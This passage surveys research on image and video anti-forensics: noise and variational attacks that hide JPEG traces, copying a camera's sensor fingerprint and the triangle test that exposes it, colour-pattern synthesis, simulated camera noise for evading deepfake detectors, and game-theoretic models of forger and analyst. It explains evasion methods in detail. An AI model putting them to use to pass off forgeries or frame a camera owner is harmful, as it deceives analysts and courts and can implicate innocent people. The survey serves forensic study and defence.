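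The second detector used calibration, a technique borrowed from the search for hidden messages. The analyst crops a few pixels from the picture's edge to shift the grid of blocks, then recalculates the coefficients. The shift barely changes the statistics of a photograph that has never been compressed, but it changes those of an attacked picture more, because the attack added its noise block by block on the old grid. Comparing a picture with a shifted copy of itself also reduces the influence of its content.

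Valenzise, Tagliasacchi and Tubaro used the graininess of the noise to detect the attack. The attack adds noise without regard to the surrounding picture, so smooth areas such as skin or sky become speckled. The noise never moves a coefficient out of the range that rounds to its old value. With a step of 10, for example, values of 16, 20 and 24 all round to 20. Recompressing the picture with the original steps therefore removes most of the speckle, while finer steps leave more of it. The analyst can recompress the picture at several settings and measure the total variation of each result, which is higher when more speckle remains.

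In *Revealing the Traces of JPEG Compression Anti-Forensics*, Valenzise, Tagliasacchi and Tubaro (2013) reported an average accuracy of 93 percent in distinguishing attacked images from genuine ones, regardless of the quantisation steps used in the original compression. Accuracy rose above 99 percent when they excluded nearly lossless compression, for which the attack needs to add very little noise. If they tested equal numbers of genuine and attacked images, 99 percent accuracy means a false-positive rate of at most 2 percent.

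In a natural image, coefficients in the same block and in neighbouring blocks are correlated, and independent noise weakens those correlations. A third group, Li, Luo and Huang (2012), used this in *Countering anti-JPEG compression forensics* to build a detector that caught about 99 percent of attacked images from UCID.

The attack matched one histogram per wave pattern and ignored most other properties of the image. Three groups each measured a different one of those properties, and all three detected the attack. By 2012 analysts were clearly ahead of a forger who only filled the gaps in the histograms with noise. The full attack, which also hid the block edges, was harder to detect.

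### Attacks built around the detectors

Fan and colleagues (2013) compared the full attack, the noise alone and their own new attack. They compressed 1,000 UCID images at random qualities between 30 and 90 and ran three detectors on them: one that measured block edges, Valenzise and colleagues' total-variation detector, and Lai and Böhme's calibration detector. In the table, a reliability of 1 means perfect detection and 0 means guessing. A negative score means the detector tended to rate attacked images as more authentic than real ones. PSNR is measured against the uncompressed original.

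| Image | Block edges | Total variation | Calibration | PSNR (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary JPEG | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 35.2 |
| Noise in the coefficients | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 31.5 |
| Noise, then median filtering | −0.21 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 30.1 |
| Fan and colleagues' attack | −0.04 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 34.3 |

The two newer detectors caught images hidden with noise alone as reliably as they caught ordinary JPEGs. Adding the median filter reduced the calibration detector's accuracy almost to chance, although the total-variation detector kept some of its power. The analysts' advantage over the forger therefore depended on which detector they used and whether the forger had also used the filter to hide the block edges.

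Hiding the compression nearly doubled the error in the image. Compression alone had left a typical error of about 4.4 grey levels, and the noise and the filter raised it to about 8.

Fan and colleagues' own attack made all three detectors perform little better than guessing and lowered image quality by only 0.9 decibels compared with the ordinary JPEG. They had published a simpler version a month earlier, in *A variational approach to JPEG anti-forensics* (2013). It smoothed block edges by reducing total variation instead of using the median filter, then adjusted the picture further to defeat the calibration detector.

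The version in the table no longer assumes a Laplace distribution. It first approximately restores the compressed picture, using a statistical model of small patches from uncompressed photographs. It then crops the restored picture by one pixel in each direction and compresses it again at the original quality. The change in each coefficient is a realistic sample of quantisation error, and the attack uses these errors to fill the gaps in the histogram.

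Fan and colleagues checked the result by measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the attacked and original histograms. Averaged over the 64 wave patterns, their method's divergence was 0.126 lower than that of Stamm and Liu's method, though it was slightly worse for average brightness alone. The divergence is calculated for one coefficient at a time, so it doesn't measure the correlations that Li and colleagues had used.

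These borrowed errors still made the picture look unnatural. The last stage therefore searches for the image x that minimises

(w₁/2) · ‖x − x₀‖² + w₂ · TV(x) + w₃ · C(x) + R(x).

The first term keeps x close to x₀, the picture where the search starts. TV(x) is the total variation of x. C(x) measures how far the coefficient variances, calculated on shifted grids, are from their expected values. R(x) is large if the patches of x would be improbable in a natural photograph. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ balance the terms.

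Two of these terms come almost directly from methods for detecting the attack. Valenzise and colleagues had used total variation, and Lai and Böhme had used statistics from shifted grids. Once these measurements were public, an attacker could minimise them too.

The attack also fooled the detector from 2003, which flagged 5 of the 1,000 attacked images and 16 of the 1,000 untouched ones. Fan and colleagues then tried six more detectors similar to the calibration detector, and their reliability averaged −0.13. This shows that the attack was not fitted to just one version of calibration, but it was already designed to account for the detector that all six resembled. The experiment did not include Li and colleagues' detector.

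Valenzise and colleagues moved from detection to attack to look for the limits of such detectors. In *Detectability-quality trade-off in JPEG counter-forensics* (2014), they strengthened the original attack by adding noise to the picture and then removing some of it. They tried both a general denoising method and one designed for JPEG images.

Fan and colleagues published a more elaborate attack the same year in *JPEG anti-forensics with improved tradeoff between forensic undetectability and image quality*. The attack first smooths the block edges, which recovers part of the lost coefficient information, and uses that information to adapt the added noise to each part of the picture. It then adjusts the coefficients to match the target histogram with the least visible damage. The last steps are a second round of smoothing and a correction against calibration. Fan and colleagues report that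 the attack defeated the existing detectors with a reasonable loss of quality and could also disguise double compression.

*Improved JPEG anti-forensics with better image visual quality and forensic undetectability* describes a later attack that removes more of the remaining graininess but takes a lot of computation. Attackers were therefore ahead again from 2013, at least against detectors that relied on a few published measurements. Their attacks also did much less damage to image quality, mostly by doing more calculation. The attack in *Deep Image Restoration For Image Anti-Forensics* (2024) uses neural networks that restore damaged images, so a forger no longer needs to build a statistical model of photographs by hand.

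### Retraining on attacked images

An analyst can give a learning algorithm many measurements and examples of attacked images instead of designing a new measurement for each attack. *Higher-Order, Adversary-Aware, Double JPEG-Detection via Selected Training on Attacked Samples* (Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi, 2017) tested this approach for detecting double compression.

The researchers used a support vector machine, a program that learns a boundary between two classes of examples, to distinguish images compressed once at quality 85 from images compressed at a lower quality and then again at 85. It used 960 measurements of each image, 686 from the relations between neighbouring pixels and 274 from the DCT coefficients. In the attacked examples, the researchers altered the picture between the two compressions.

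They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), as Saberi and colleagues did. Here, it is the probability that the detector ranks a twice-compressed image above a once-compressed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Before it was trained on any attacks, the detector separated single from double compression perfectly, with an AUC of 1. Against Stamm and colleagues' method of hiding block edges, its AUC was 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. Just shrinking the image by a tenth between compressions lowered the AUC from 1 to 0.49.

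Nobody can train a detector on every possible attack, so Barni and colleagues chose two of the most damaging, the block-edge attack and shrinking. The table gives the detector's AUC before and after they added examples of both to the training data.

| Processing between compressions | Used in retraining? | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Hiding block edges | Yes | 0.43 | 0.96 |
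| Shrinking by a tenth (bicubic) | Yes | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Rotation by 5 degrees (bicubic) | No | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Median filtering | No | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Denoising | No | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Local contrast enhancement | No | 0.98 | 0.92 |

Retraining also helped against several kinds of processing that were missing from the training set, though it made the detector somewhat worse at handling local contrast enhancement. Median filtering is already part of the block-edge attack, and rotation interpolates pixels much as shrinking does, so the detector had been trained on something similar to both. Shrinking with a cruder form of interpolation, which copies the nearest pixel, was less like the training examples, and the AUC was only 0.80. Adding examples of it to the training set raised the AUC to 0.92.

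The detector also performed worse when the two quality settings were close together. For compression at 80 and then 85, even the final version scored only 0.79 on denoised images. Its AUC on ordinary double compression fell from 0.99 to 0.92 when about 70 percent of the test images came from a collection not used in training.

In these tests, analysts could again defeat Stamm and colleagues' block-edge attack. But the experiment left out Fan and colleagues' attacks, and no one designed an attack against the retrained detector. Developers of deepfake detectors also retrain them to resist attacks, a method called adversarial training, and face the same question of what happens when the attacker adapts.

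An analyst can make it harder for attackers to adapt by keeping part of the detector secret. *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection* (Chen, Tondi and colleagues, 2018) argues that retraining and similar defences only partly protect a detector if the attacker knows which measurements it uses. It proposes that the analyst choose a random subset of a large set of measurements and keep the choice secret. An attacker who knows everything else then has to design the attack against a detector that uses the full set.

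A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose a detector has 400 independent measurements, each of which separates edited from original images only slightly, averaging 0.3 standard deviations above zero for one kind of image and 0.3 below for the other. A detector that uses all 400 is almost never wrong, and one that uses a random 100 is wrong only about 0.13 percent of the time. Now suppose an attacker shifts every measurement of an edited image by the same amount, just enough to put the image on the full detector's decision boundary. A detector that uses 100 secret measurements will still catch the image about half the time, so the attacker has to change the image more to escape reliably.

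Chen and colleagues' experiments on median filtering and a kind of contrast enhancement are consistent with this reasoning. Attacks had to be considerably stronger to succeed, and detection accuracy barely fell when there was no attack. They did not test JPEG compression. They also assumed that the attacker cannot submit images to the detector and see the results, so their findings do not cover a detection service that anyone can query.

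## Forging the marks of a camera

The attacks on resizing, contrast and JPEG detectors mostly remove evidence, but some forgeries need evidence added. To blame a picture on someone else's camera, or to pass off a synthetic image as a photograph, a forger has to add the marks a camera would have left. Two marks that researchers have studied closely are the noise pattern of an individual sensor and the pattern a camera creates when it fills in missing colours.

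### Sensor noise as a fingerprint

No two elements of an image sensor respond to light in exactly the same way. A pixel that is 1 percent too sensitive records 202 where it should record 200, and 20.2 where it should record 20. The camera repeats these errors at the same positions in every picture. Researchers call the pattern photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU) and treat it as the camera's fingerprint. It is faint in dark areas, because each error is proportional to the light received, and it disappears where overexposed pixels have reached their maximum value.

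To estimate the fingerprint, an analyst runs a denoising filter F on each of several pictures from the camera and subtracts the result from the original. This leaves a noise residual, W = I − F(I). A single residual consists mostly of random noise and scraps of the scene that the filter failed to separate. Over many pictures these largely cancel out, while the fingerprint remains. Quiring, Kirchner and Rieck (2019), in *On the Security and Applicability of Fragile Camera Fingerprints*, give the standard estimate as

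K̂ = Σ WᵢIᵢ / Σ Iᵢ²,

where the sums run over the pictures and the calculation is separate for each pixel. To test whether the camera took a picture J, the analyst computes the correlation

ρ = corr(W_J, J·K̂)

and attributes J to the camera if ρ exceeds a threshold. Pictures from other cameras show how high to set it. Even small correlations can be convincing. If the noise in a picture of four million pixels is independent from pixel to pixel, chance correlations have a standard deviation of only 0.0005, so a value of 0.05 is a hundred times larger.

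### Replacing one camera's pattern with another's

Gloe, Kirchner and colleagues attacked an early version of this test in *Can We Trust Digital Image Forensics?* (2007). They assumed the forger has the camera that took the picture and can measure its sensor directly. Böhme and Kirchner, who both worked on the attack, describe how it works.

The forger first takes a series of dark frames, in which no light reaches the sensor, and averages them to find D, the signal that each pixel produces in the dark. The forger then photographs an evenly lit surface several times, subtracts D and averages the results. This gives the flat-field frame F, which records each pixel's sensitivity. Subtracting D from the picture and dividing by F removes the camera's pattern:

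I_clean = (I − D) / (αF),

where α keeps the average brightness unchanged. To insert the pattern of a second camera, with frames F′ and D′, the forger reverses the calculation:

I_forged = α · I_clean · F′ + D′.

Suppose a pixel on the first camera reads 205, including a dark signal of 3, and is 1 percent too sensitive. Its cleaned value is (205 − 3) / 1.01 = 200. If the pixel at the same position on the second camera is 2 percent too insensitive and has a dark signal of 1, the forged value is 200 × 0.98 + 1 = 197.

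The researchers took pictures with a Canon S70 and tried to make them look like pictures from a Canon S45. They averaged 20 dark and 20 evenly lit frames. They used 350 images from each device, including a Canon Ixus and an Epson scanner for comparison. After they divided out the S70's pattern, its pictures correlated with that pattern almost as weakly as pictures from unrelated devices did. When they inserted the S45's pattern, the pictures correlated strongly with the S45. The forged correlations were distributed slightly differently from genuine ones, but Böhme and Kirchner thought that an analyst with only a few images would struggle to use this difference. Other researchers have since repeated the attack, including on phone cameras.

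The average PSNR was below 30 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of more than eight grey levels. This figure overstates the damage because PSNR counts every change as an error, even an improvement, and dividing by a flat-field frame is a recognised way to improve a picture.

### The triangle test

A forger who wants to frame a stranger usually has to estimate the fingerprint of the stranger's camera from pictures the stranger has posted online, because the forger cannot borrow the camera itself. The forger then adds that estimate to a picture from a different camera. Goljan, Fridrich and Chen (2010), in *Sensor Noise Camera Identification*, found a way for the camera's owner to expose the forgery.

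The forger estimates the camera's sensor pattern by averaging the residuals of stolen pictures. Each residual also contains random noise and traces of its picture's scene, which the forger adds to the forgery along with the pattern. The forgery therefore has more in common with a stolen picture than two genuine pictures from the same camera would have with each other, since those would share only the sensor pattern.

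The owner makes a fresh fingerprint estimate K̂_A from new pictures, which the forger cannot have used. For each public picture I and the disputed picture J, the owner then calculates three correlations, one for each side of a triangle. Two of them compare the residuals of I and J with the fingerprint, and the third, c, compares the two residuals directly. If the residuals share only the fingerprint, c should be close to

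ĉ = μ · corr(W_I, I·K̂_A) · corr(W_J, J·K̂_A) / q².

The factor μ corrects for differences in how the two pictures' content affects the fingerprint's strength, and q measures the quality of the owner's estimate. In the experiments, 15 evenly lit pictures gave a q of 0.806. If both residuals have a correlation of 0.1 with the fingerprint and μ is 1, the predicted correlation is about 0.015, so a measured correlation of 0.03 would suggest that the forger had used I.

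The prediction is inexact, so Goljan and colleagues calibrated it on 669 pictures that the forger had not used. They fitted a straight line with slope λ and flagged a picture as stolen if c − λĉ exceeded a threshold t, chosen to fix the false-alarm rate.

The experiment used six pictures from a Canon A520, forged to look as if they came from a Canon G2. It also included a second version of the test, for an owner who has none of the stolen pictures but has two forgeries made with the same estimated fingerprint. The two forgeries share remnants of the stolen pictures, so the owner can compare the forgeries with each other. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates among the six pictures, at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000.

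| Pictures used to estimate the fingerprint | Stolen pictures identified | Second forgeries identified |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 82–99% |
| 50 | 60–100% | 63–95% |
| 100 | 20–76% | 40–85% |

The false-alarm rate applies to each comparison, so someone who tests 700 public pictures against a genuine photograph has about a 50 percent chance of at least one false match, if the comparisons are independent. One match is therefore weak evidence, but twenty would be very hard to explain by chance, since fewer than one false match is expected.

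The owner can also combine weak results from many pictures. For one forgery based on 100 stolen pictures, testing each picture separately identified 48 percent of them. Goljan and colleagues then drew 40 pictures at random from a set of 200, half of which the forger had used, and tested all 40 together. This detected the theft about 99 percent of the time at the same false-alarm rate.

The test has several weaknesses. Each stolen picture's share of the average shrinks as the forger collects more of them, and Goljan and colleagues expected individual comparisons to be unreliable above about 200 pictures. The test did worst on a forgery in which an overexposed sky filled 27.6 percent of the frame, probably because the calculation assumed a fingerprint in pixels that could not hold one. An owner who has only one forgery and none of the pictures used to make it has nothing to compare. A forger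 could cause this by borrowing the camera, taking the necessary pictures and deleting them.

### Spreading the evidence, and withholding part of the fingerprint

Forgers also adapted. *Anti-Forensics of Camera Identification and the Triangle Test by Improved Fingerprint-Copy Attack* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack that builds the fake fingerprint block by block, using a different random selection of stolen pictures for each block, so that the remnants of any one picture are scattered across the forgery. In experiments on 2,900 images from four cameras, the method fooled camera identification about as well as the ordinary attack at the same image quality, and made the triangle test significantly less effective. Other researchers have modelled this contest over an image's source as a game.

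A stronger fake fingerprint is more likely to pass the camera test, but it also adds more noise from the stolen pictures to the forgery.

Even against the ordinary attack, the triangle test may require the owner to search every picture they have ever made public. Quiring and colleagues point out that this rules out the test for some uses, such as recognising a phone by its camera at each login. They studied a defence that Quiring and Kirchner had proposed, in which the owner publishes only JPEG files and keeps uncompressed pictures private.

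JPEG compression rounds many of the coefficients for fine detail to zero, so a fingerprint estimated from JPEG files lacks most of its finest detail. The owner can estimate the missing detail from the private pictures. If someone presents an uncompressed picture as the owner's, the analyst tests it for that detail alone, which a forger working from public files could not have copied.

The defence depends on how heavily the public files are compressed. Quiring and colleagues collected more than 1.4 million JPEG images from Twitter, Instagram, Flickr and two other sites, and found an average quality setting of 83.5. They concluded that the fine part of the fingerprint identifies cameras reliably at common compression levels, even under attack. But the defence cannot help when the disputed file is itself a JPEG, because compression would have removed the same detail from a genuine picture.

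Böhme and Kirchner argued that keeping forensic methods secret is bound to fail, partly because independent experts must be able to examine them in court. This defence avoids that objection because the method is public and only the owner's data are secret. The data work like a password, and an owner who hands over uncompressed pictures as proof may reveal that secret. Quiring and colleagues therefore suggest combining the test with cryptographic safeguards.

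### Rebuilding the colour pattern

Forging a sensor's noise makes a picture look as if it came from a particular camera. A forger who only needs an edited picture to pass as an unedited photograph may have to restore a more general mark. This is the pattern a camera leaves when it fills in the two colours missing at each pixel. An analyst can look for this pattern much as they would look for resizing. The spectrum of an untouched picture has peaks at known positions. Median filtering and many other edits remove these peaks, so their absence suggests manipulation.

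The simplest way for a forger to restore the pattern is to repeat the camera's procedure, keeping one colour value at each pixel and interpolating the other two again. But this discards two thirds of the colour values in the edited picture.

Kirchner and Böhme (2009), in *Synthesis of color filter array pattern in digital images*, found a less wasteful method. They looked for the set of sensor readings that would reproduce the edited picture as closely as possible after interpolation. If y is one colour channel of the edited picture, x the unknown readings and H the matrix of interpolation weights, the method minimises

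‖y − Hx‖²,

and the solution is x = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀy. Interpolating x gives the forged channel.

For example, three neighbouring pixels might have red values of 10, 18 and 20 after editing, where the sensor would have measured red only at the first and third. Keeping those two values and interpolating the middle one gives 10, 15 and 20, with a squared error of 9. The least-squares method gives 11, 16 and 21. The middle value is still the average of its neighbours, but the squared error is only 6 because the method spreads the change over all three pixels.

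For a full-size photograph, H has as many rows and columns as the picture has pixels, so inverting it directly is impractical. Most of its entries are zero and the rest follow a regular pattern, so Kirchner and Böhme could derive algorithms whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of pixels. The median gain in PSNR over simple reinterpolation was 1.2 decibels for red and 0.9 for green, equivalent to cutting the mean squared error by about 24 and 19 percent.

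They tested the attack on 1,000 images. The detector scored each image from 0 to 1 according to the strength of its peaks. Before the attack, a threshold of 0.4 perfectly separated the original images from the manipulated ones. After it, every manipulated image scored above the threshold.

The forged patterns were also stronger than the real ones, so the forged pictures tended to score as more authentic than the originals. Böhme and Kirchner think this is most likely because a camera continues to process the picture after filling in the colours, which blurs the pattern. The forger interpolates last, so the forged pattern isn't blurred.

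A detector that checks only whether the score exceeds 0.4 ignores this excess. An analyst who knows how genuine pictures score can do better by comparing how probable the score is for a genuine picture and for a forgery. If 2 percent of genuine pictures and 40 percent of forged ones scored above 0.95, for example, a score in that range would be twenty times as likely from a forgery as from a genuine picture. A high score can therefore count against a picture as much as a low one. The noise attack on contrast detectors had a similar flaw, since it made histograms smoother than those of many natural photographs. Goljan and colleagues also warn that a forger can make a copied sensor fingerprint suspiciously strong.

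Böhme and Kirchner suggest that a forger could blend the forged picture with the version before the repair until a detector's scores resemble those for real photographs. In 2012 they knew of nobody who had tried this. The blend would match real photographs on that detector's scores, but a different measurement of the same pattern might still show a difference.

The forger also has to keep the camera's marks consistent. Each camera model has its own JPEG quantisation tables, colour interpolation and file structure. If a picture carries one camera's sensor fingerprint and another model's quantisation table, it did not come straight from the camera. Recompressing it with the right table can leave traces of double compression. In their experiments, Goljan and colleagues assumed that the forger had avoided all these mistakes, for instance by using a second camera of the same model.

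### Simulated cameras for synthetic pictures

A deepfake generator has no sensor, so its pictures lack genuine camera noise. *ISPCloak* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulating that noise would fool deepfake detectors. In a real photograph, random noise grows with brightness because light arrives as individual photons. The camera's processing then mixes the noise across neighbouring pixels and colours. Zhao and colleagues report that AI-generated images have roughly the same amount of noise at every brightness.

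One attack weakens the traces left by the image generator, estimates what a camera sensor would have recorded, adds simulated sensor noise, and then processes the result as a camera would. It doesn't change the depicted scene or require access to the detector or a surrogate for it. An earlier attack, SpoC, trained a GAN to add the traces of a particular camera model to synthetic images.

Zhao and colleagues tested four detectors on three collections of synthetic and manipulated images. The average success rate ranged from 55 to almost 100 percent, depending on the detector and the collection. On FaceForensics++, the only collection of manipulated faces, it ranged from 65 to 96 percent. The average PSNR on one of the other collections was 35.6 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about four grey levels.

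They also removed parts of the attack to see which mattered. Against SAFE, the detector that had struggled with unfamiliar content in Jia and colleagues' comparison, adding noise without the camera processing succeeded 63 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the full attack. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how realistic the processing is. But the full attack also changed the pictures more, with a typical error of 4.3 grey levels instead of 1.6, and a larger change might fool a detector more often even if it didn't resemble camera processing.

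A second group's results suggest that simulated camera processing is not always so effective. *WildFakeToolBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of it as one of six standard kinds of image processing, alongside methods collected from the web. The test used 105 pictures from five generators and counted only those a detector had initially caught. Each method had five attempts per picture, and one success was enough. Even so, the best of the six standard methods evaded the six detectors only 7 to 55 percent of the time. The 55 percent was against AIDE, which Zhao and colleagues' attack had fooled 83 to 97 percent of the time. The two groups used different implementations and pictures, either of which could explain the gap.

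The noise that Zhao and colleagues simulate is random and follows only the general statistics of a camera. They call it an authentic hardware fingerprint, but in the older sense of the term, a sensor's fingerprint stays the same from picture to picture. The simulated noise could help a deepfake pass as a photograph from some camera, but it would not match the reference pattern of a particular one. An analyst can therefore still run the correlation test if someone says that their own camera took the picture and can produce the camera.

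That check is becoming less reliable for genuine photographs. It requires each pixel to line up with the sensor element that recorded it. *Sensor Fingerprints*, a book chapter on camera identification, explains that many newer processing steps interfere with this alignment, especially in smartphones. Lens correction and image stabilisation shift or warp the picture, and high-dynamic-range photography combines several exposures. A photograph may therefore fail to match the phone that took it, so an analyst who finds no match cannot conclude that the picture is synthetic.

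## Attacker and analyst modelled as players in a game

Attackers and analysts have countered each other's methods over several rounds involving contrast changes, JPEG compression and camera noise. Barni and colleagues call this a never-ending loop whose outcome is hard to foresee. Some researchers have tried to predict it with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. If the contest has one, they can use it to predict how many forgeries the analyst will catch once both sides have finished adapting.

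### Hiding deleted video frames

*Temporal Forensics and Anti-Forensics for Motion Compensated Video* (Stamm, Lin and Liu, 2012) studies a forger who removes frames from a video. Stamm's doctoral dissertation, *Digital Multimedia Forensics and Anti-Forensics* (2012), describes the experiments and the game in detail.

Video encoders save space by storing only some frames as complete pictures. They predict others, called P-frames, from earlier frames by shifting blocks of pixels, then store the shifts (motion vectors) and the prediction error. Each group of frames begins with a complete picture, and frames in the same group share compression errors. If a forger deletes six frames from the start of a video and saves it again, each new group contains frames from two old groups. Once in each new group, the encoder predicts a P-frame from a frame that belonged to a different old group, and the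 prediction error jumps. Stamm's test videos had three P-frames in each group, so the error jumped at every third P-frame.

One of Stamm's detectors uses a Fourier transform to look for this regular pattern. Another measures the overall size of the jumps, because some encoders vary the length of the groups. Both caught at least 85 percent of altered videos at a false-positive rate below 5 percent.

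The forger can't easily lower the jumps in prediction error, because the encoder has already made the error as small as it can. Stamm's attack instead raises the error of the other P-frames by choosing worse motion vectors. The picture barely changes, because the file stores the larger error and the video player corrects for it. But the motion vectors no longer match the movement in the scene, so an analyst can check for the attack by estimating the movement again and comparing the two.

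The forger now has to choose how strongly to conceal the deletion, from k = 0 (not at all) to k = 1 (fully). The analyst runs both tests and can tolerate only a certain total rate of false alarms. Out of this budget, the analyst gives a share η to the deletion test and the rest to the concealment test. The analyst's payoff U₁ is the probability that at least one test flags a forged video. The forger's payoff is

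U₂(k, η) = −U₁(k, η) − γ,

where γ measures visible damage to the video. Stamm set γ to zero because this attack does almost none, so whatever one player gains the other loses.

A forger may do best with partial concealment. Suppose the deletion test catches 90 percent of forgeries with no concealment, 20 percent at half strength and 5 percent at full strength, while the concealment test catches 0, 25 and 80 percent. If the tests err independently, together they catch 90, 40 and 81 percent, so the forger is caught least often at half strength.

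Stamm found the real equilibrium numerically, by trying different strengths and thresholds on 36 videos. With false alarms limited to 8.3 percent, the forger's best strength was 0.4 and the tests caught 38.9 percent of forgeries. The table gives the equilibrium strengths at several false-alarm limits. Where it lists more than one strength for a limit, they worked equally well for the forger.

| False-alarm budget | Authentic videos wrongly flagged, out of 36 | Forger's best strength |
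|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 5.6% | 2 | 0.7 |
| 8.3% | 3 | 0.4 |
| 11.1% | 4 | 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 |
| 13.9% | 5 | 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 |
| 16.7% | 6 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.5 |

At every level in the table, the analyst did best by giving the whole budget to the concealment test. The deletion test still ran, but with a threshold that no authentic video reached. Even weak concealment disabled the deletion test, but the concealment test could still detect it.

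The analyst caught fewer than half the forgeries with a budget of 10 percent or less, and at least 85 percent of them with a budget above 15 percent. But the collection had only 36 videos. The 38.9 percent is 14 of them, so sampling error alone could put the true rate between about 25 and 55 percent.

The result also depends on who moves first. In Stamm's game, the analyst sets the thresholds and then the forger responds, an order that suits a published detector. If both had to choose at the same time, there might be no stable pair of fixed choices, and each player might have to randomise.

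Zeng, Liu and colleagues apply the approach to copied camera fingerprints in *A Framework of Camera Source Identification Bayesian Game*. They detect the copying from the picture's noise level, so unlike the triangle test, their method doesn't require a search for the stolen pictures. They analyse the game both for players with complete information and for players who lack some of it.

### How much change makes two sources indistinguishable

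Stamm's forger can only adjust the strength of one attack. In *The Source Identification Game*, Barni and Tondi (2013) set up a more general game, which they developed in later papers. An authentic source X and another source Y each produce long sequences of independent symbols, such as pixel values. The forger takes a sequence from Y and may change it in any way, as long as the average change per symbol is at most L. The analyst has to decide whether the result came from X.

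The analyst may use only a histogram of the symbols. For a sequence of n symbols, the false-positive probability must be no more than 2^(−λn), where the analyst chooses λ. The forger wants to maximise the probability that the analyst accepts a forgery.

At equilibrium, the analyst accepts a sequence with histogram P if

D(P ‖ P_X) < λ − m · log₂(n + 1) / n,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here in bits, P_X the distribution of the authentic source and m the number of possible symbols. The forger makes whatever permitted change brings this divergence lowest. The analyst's rule is the best one whatever the forger does, and neither player needs to know the distribution of Y.

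Barni and Tondi proved that this equilibrium holds asymptotically, as the sequence length grows without limit. With two symbols and λ = 0.01, the last term is about 0.02 for 1,000 pixels, which exceeds λ, so the rule would reject everything. For 10,000 pixels, the term is 0.0027.

Barni and Tondi (2014), in *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, then worked out when the analyst must lose. The answer is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, as if each were a pile of soil:

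EMD(P_Y, P_X) = min Σ S(i, j) · d(i, j).

Here S(i, j) is the share of symbols that the forger changes from i to j, and d(i, j) is the distortion each such change causes. The minimum is over all plans that turn P_Y into P_X. If the distance is no more than L, the analyst cannot reliably tell the sources apart, however long the sequence. If it is greater than L, the analyst can make both kinds of error shrink exponentially as the sequence grows. Barni and Tondi call this distance the security margin.

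The simplest case has two symbols, black and white, and measures distortion as the fraction of pixels changed. Suppose the authentic source produces 60 percent white pixels and the other source 50 percent. The security margin is the difference, 0.1. A forger who may change 10 percent of the pixels can turn each black pixel white with probability 0.2. The result is 60 percent white and its pixels are still independent, so no test can distinguish it from the authentic source.

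A forger who may change only 5 percent of the pixels reaches 55 percent white. In a sequence of 1,000 pixels, this leaves 50 white pixels too few, a shortfall of about three standard deviations. In a sequence of 10,000, the shortfall is about ten standard deviations, so the analyst wins easily.

Random noise that flipped 10 percent of the pixels would not help the forger, because it would turn as many pixels from white to black as from black to white. Barni and Tondi use this contrast to show how robustness differs from security.

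They also derived a formula for costs measured by squared error. If the two distributions have the same shape, for instance if both are Gaussian, the margin is

(μ_X − μ_Y)² + (σ_X − σ_Y)²,

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Suppose noise in photographs has a standard deviation of 5 grey levels and noise in synthetic pictures 3, with the same mean. The margin is 4, equivalent to a PSNR of 42 decibels. Many published attacks change images more than that, so an analyst who measured only how often each noise value occurs would have little protection.

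Real analysts have to learn the authentic distribution from examples. *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data* (2013) covers this case, which favours the forger. Barni and Tondi nevertheless proved that the security margin stays the same if the number of examples grows in proportion to the sequence length. *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training* (2017) extends the game to attackers who can tamper with those examples.

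*Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (2018) also lets the attacker alter authentic sequences before the analyst sees them. Such an attacker could be someone who wants a real photograph dismissed as a fake. In the black-and-white example, changing 5 percent of the pixels in images from each source would be enough to make the two sources indistinguishable, because images from both could then be 55 percent white.

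### Whether more detectors make forgery harder

Popescu and Farid conjectured that fooling every detector at once becomes steadily harder as the number of detectors grows. This follows partly from logic, because a forgery that passes ten tests also passes any nine of them, so adding a test can never help the forger if the other thresholds stay the same. However, ten independent tests that each wrongly flag 1 percent of authentic images together flag 9.6 percent. To keep the total at 1 percent, the analyst has to lower each test's false-alarm rate to about 0.1 percent, which makes each one miss more forgeries.

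In Stamm's results, the two tests together caught fewer forgeries than either caught alone at the same false-alarm rate of 8.3 percent. But the single tests faced forgers who had not adapted to them, so this doesn't mean that the second test hurt the analyst.

A fairer comparison is with a deletion test facing full concealment. Stamm measured how much of each detector's advantage over random guessing the attack removed. The attack removed all of it for the detector that measures the overall size of the jumps, and at least 70 percent for the one that looks for a regular pattern. At a false-alarm budget of 8.3 percent, the better detector would therefore catch at most about 36 percent of fully concealed forgeries, so adding the concealment test may have gained the analyst very little. At 16.7 percent, that limit rises to about 42 percent, but the two tests together caught at least 85 percent.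 The concealment test was therefore valuable to an analyst who could accept many false alarms, but perhaps not to one who could accept fewer.

Adding more histogram detectors does not stop a forger who already matches the histogram. Detectors of other properties did catch the noise attack on JPEG histograms, and hiding a contrast change from two kinds of detector damaged the picture more than hiding it from one. Both cases support the conjecture, but only for detectors that measure different properties.

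Choosing measurements at random and keeping the choice secret has a similar effect, because the forger has to prepare for many possible detectors. In Chen and colleagues' mathematical model, the measurements of manipulated images average u and those of originals −u, where u is a list of numbers, one for each measurement. Both kinds of image have the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the measurements vary together. The best detector's error rate depends on

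z = √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u),

and falls as z grows. For 400 independent measurements that each average 0.3 standard deviations from zero, z is 0.3 × √400 = 6, and for a random 100 of them it is 3.

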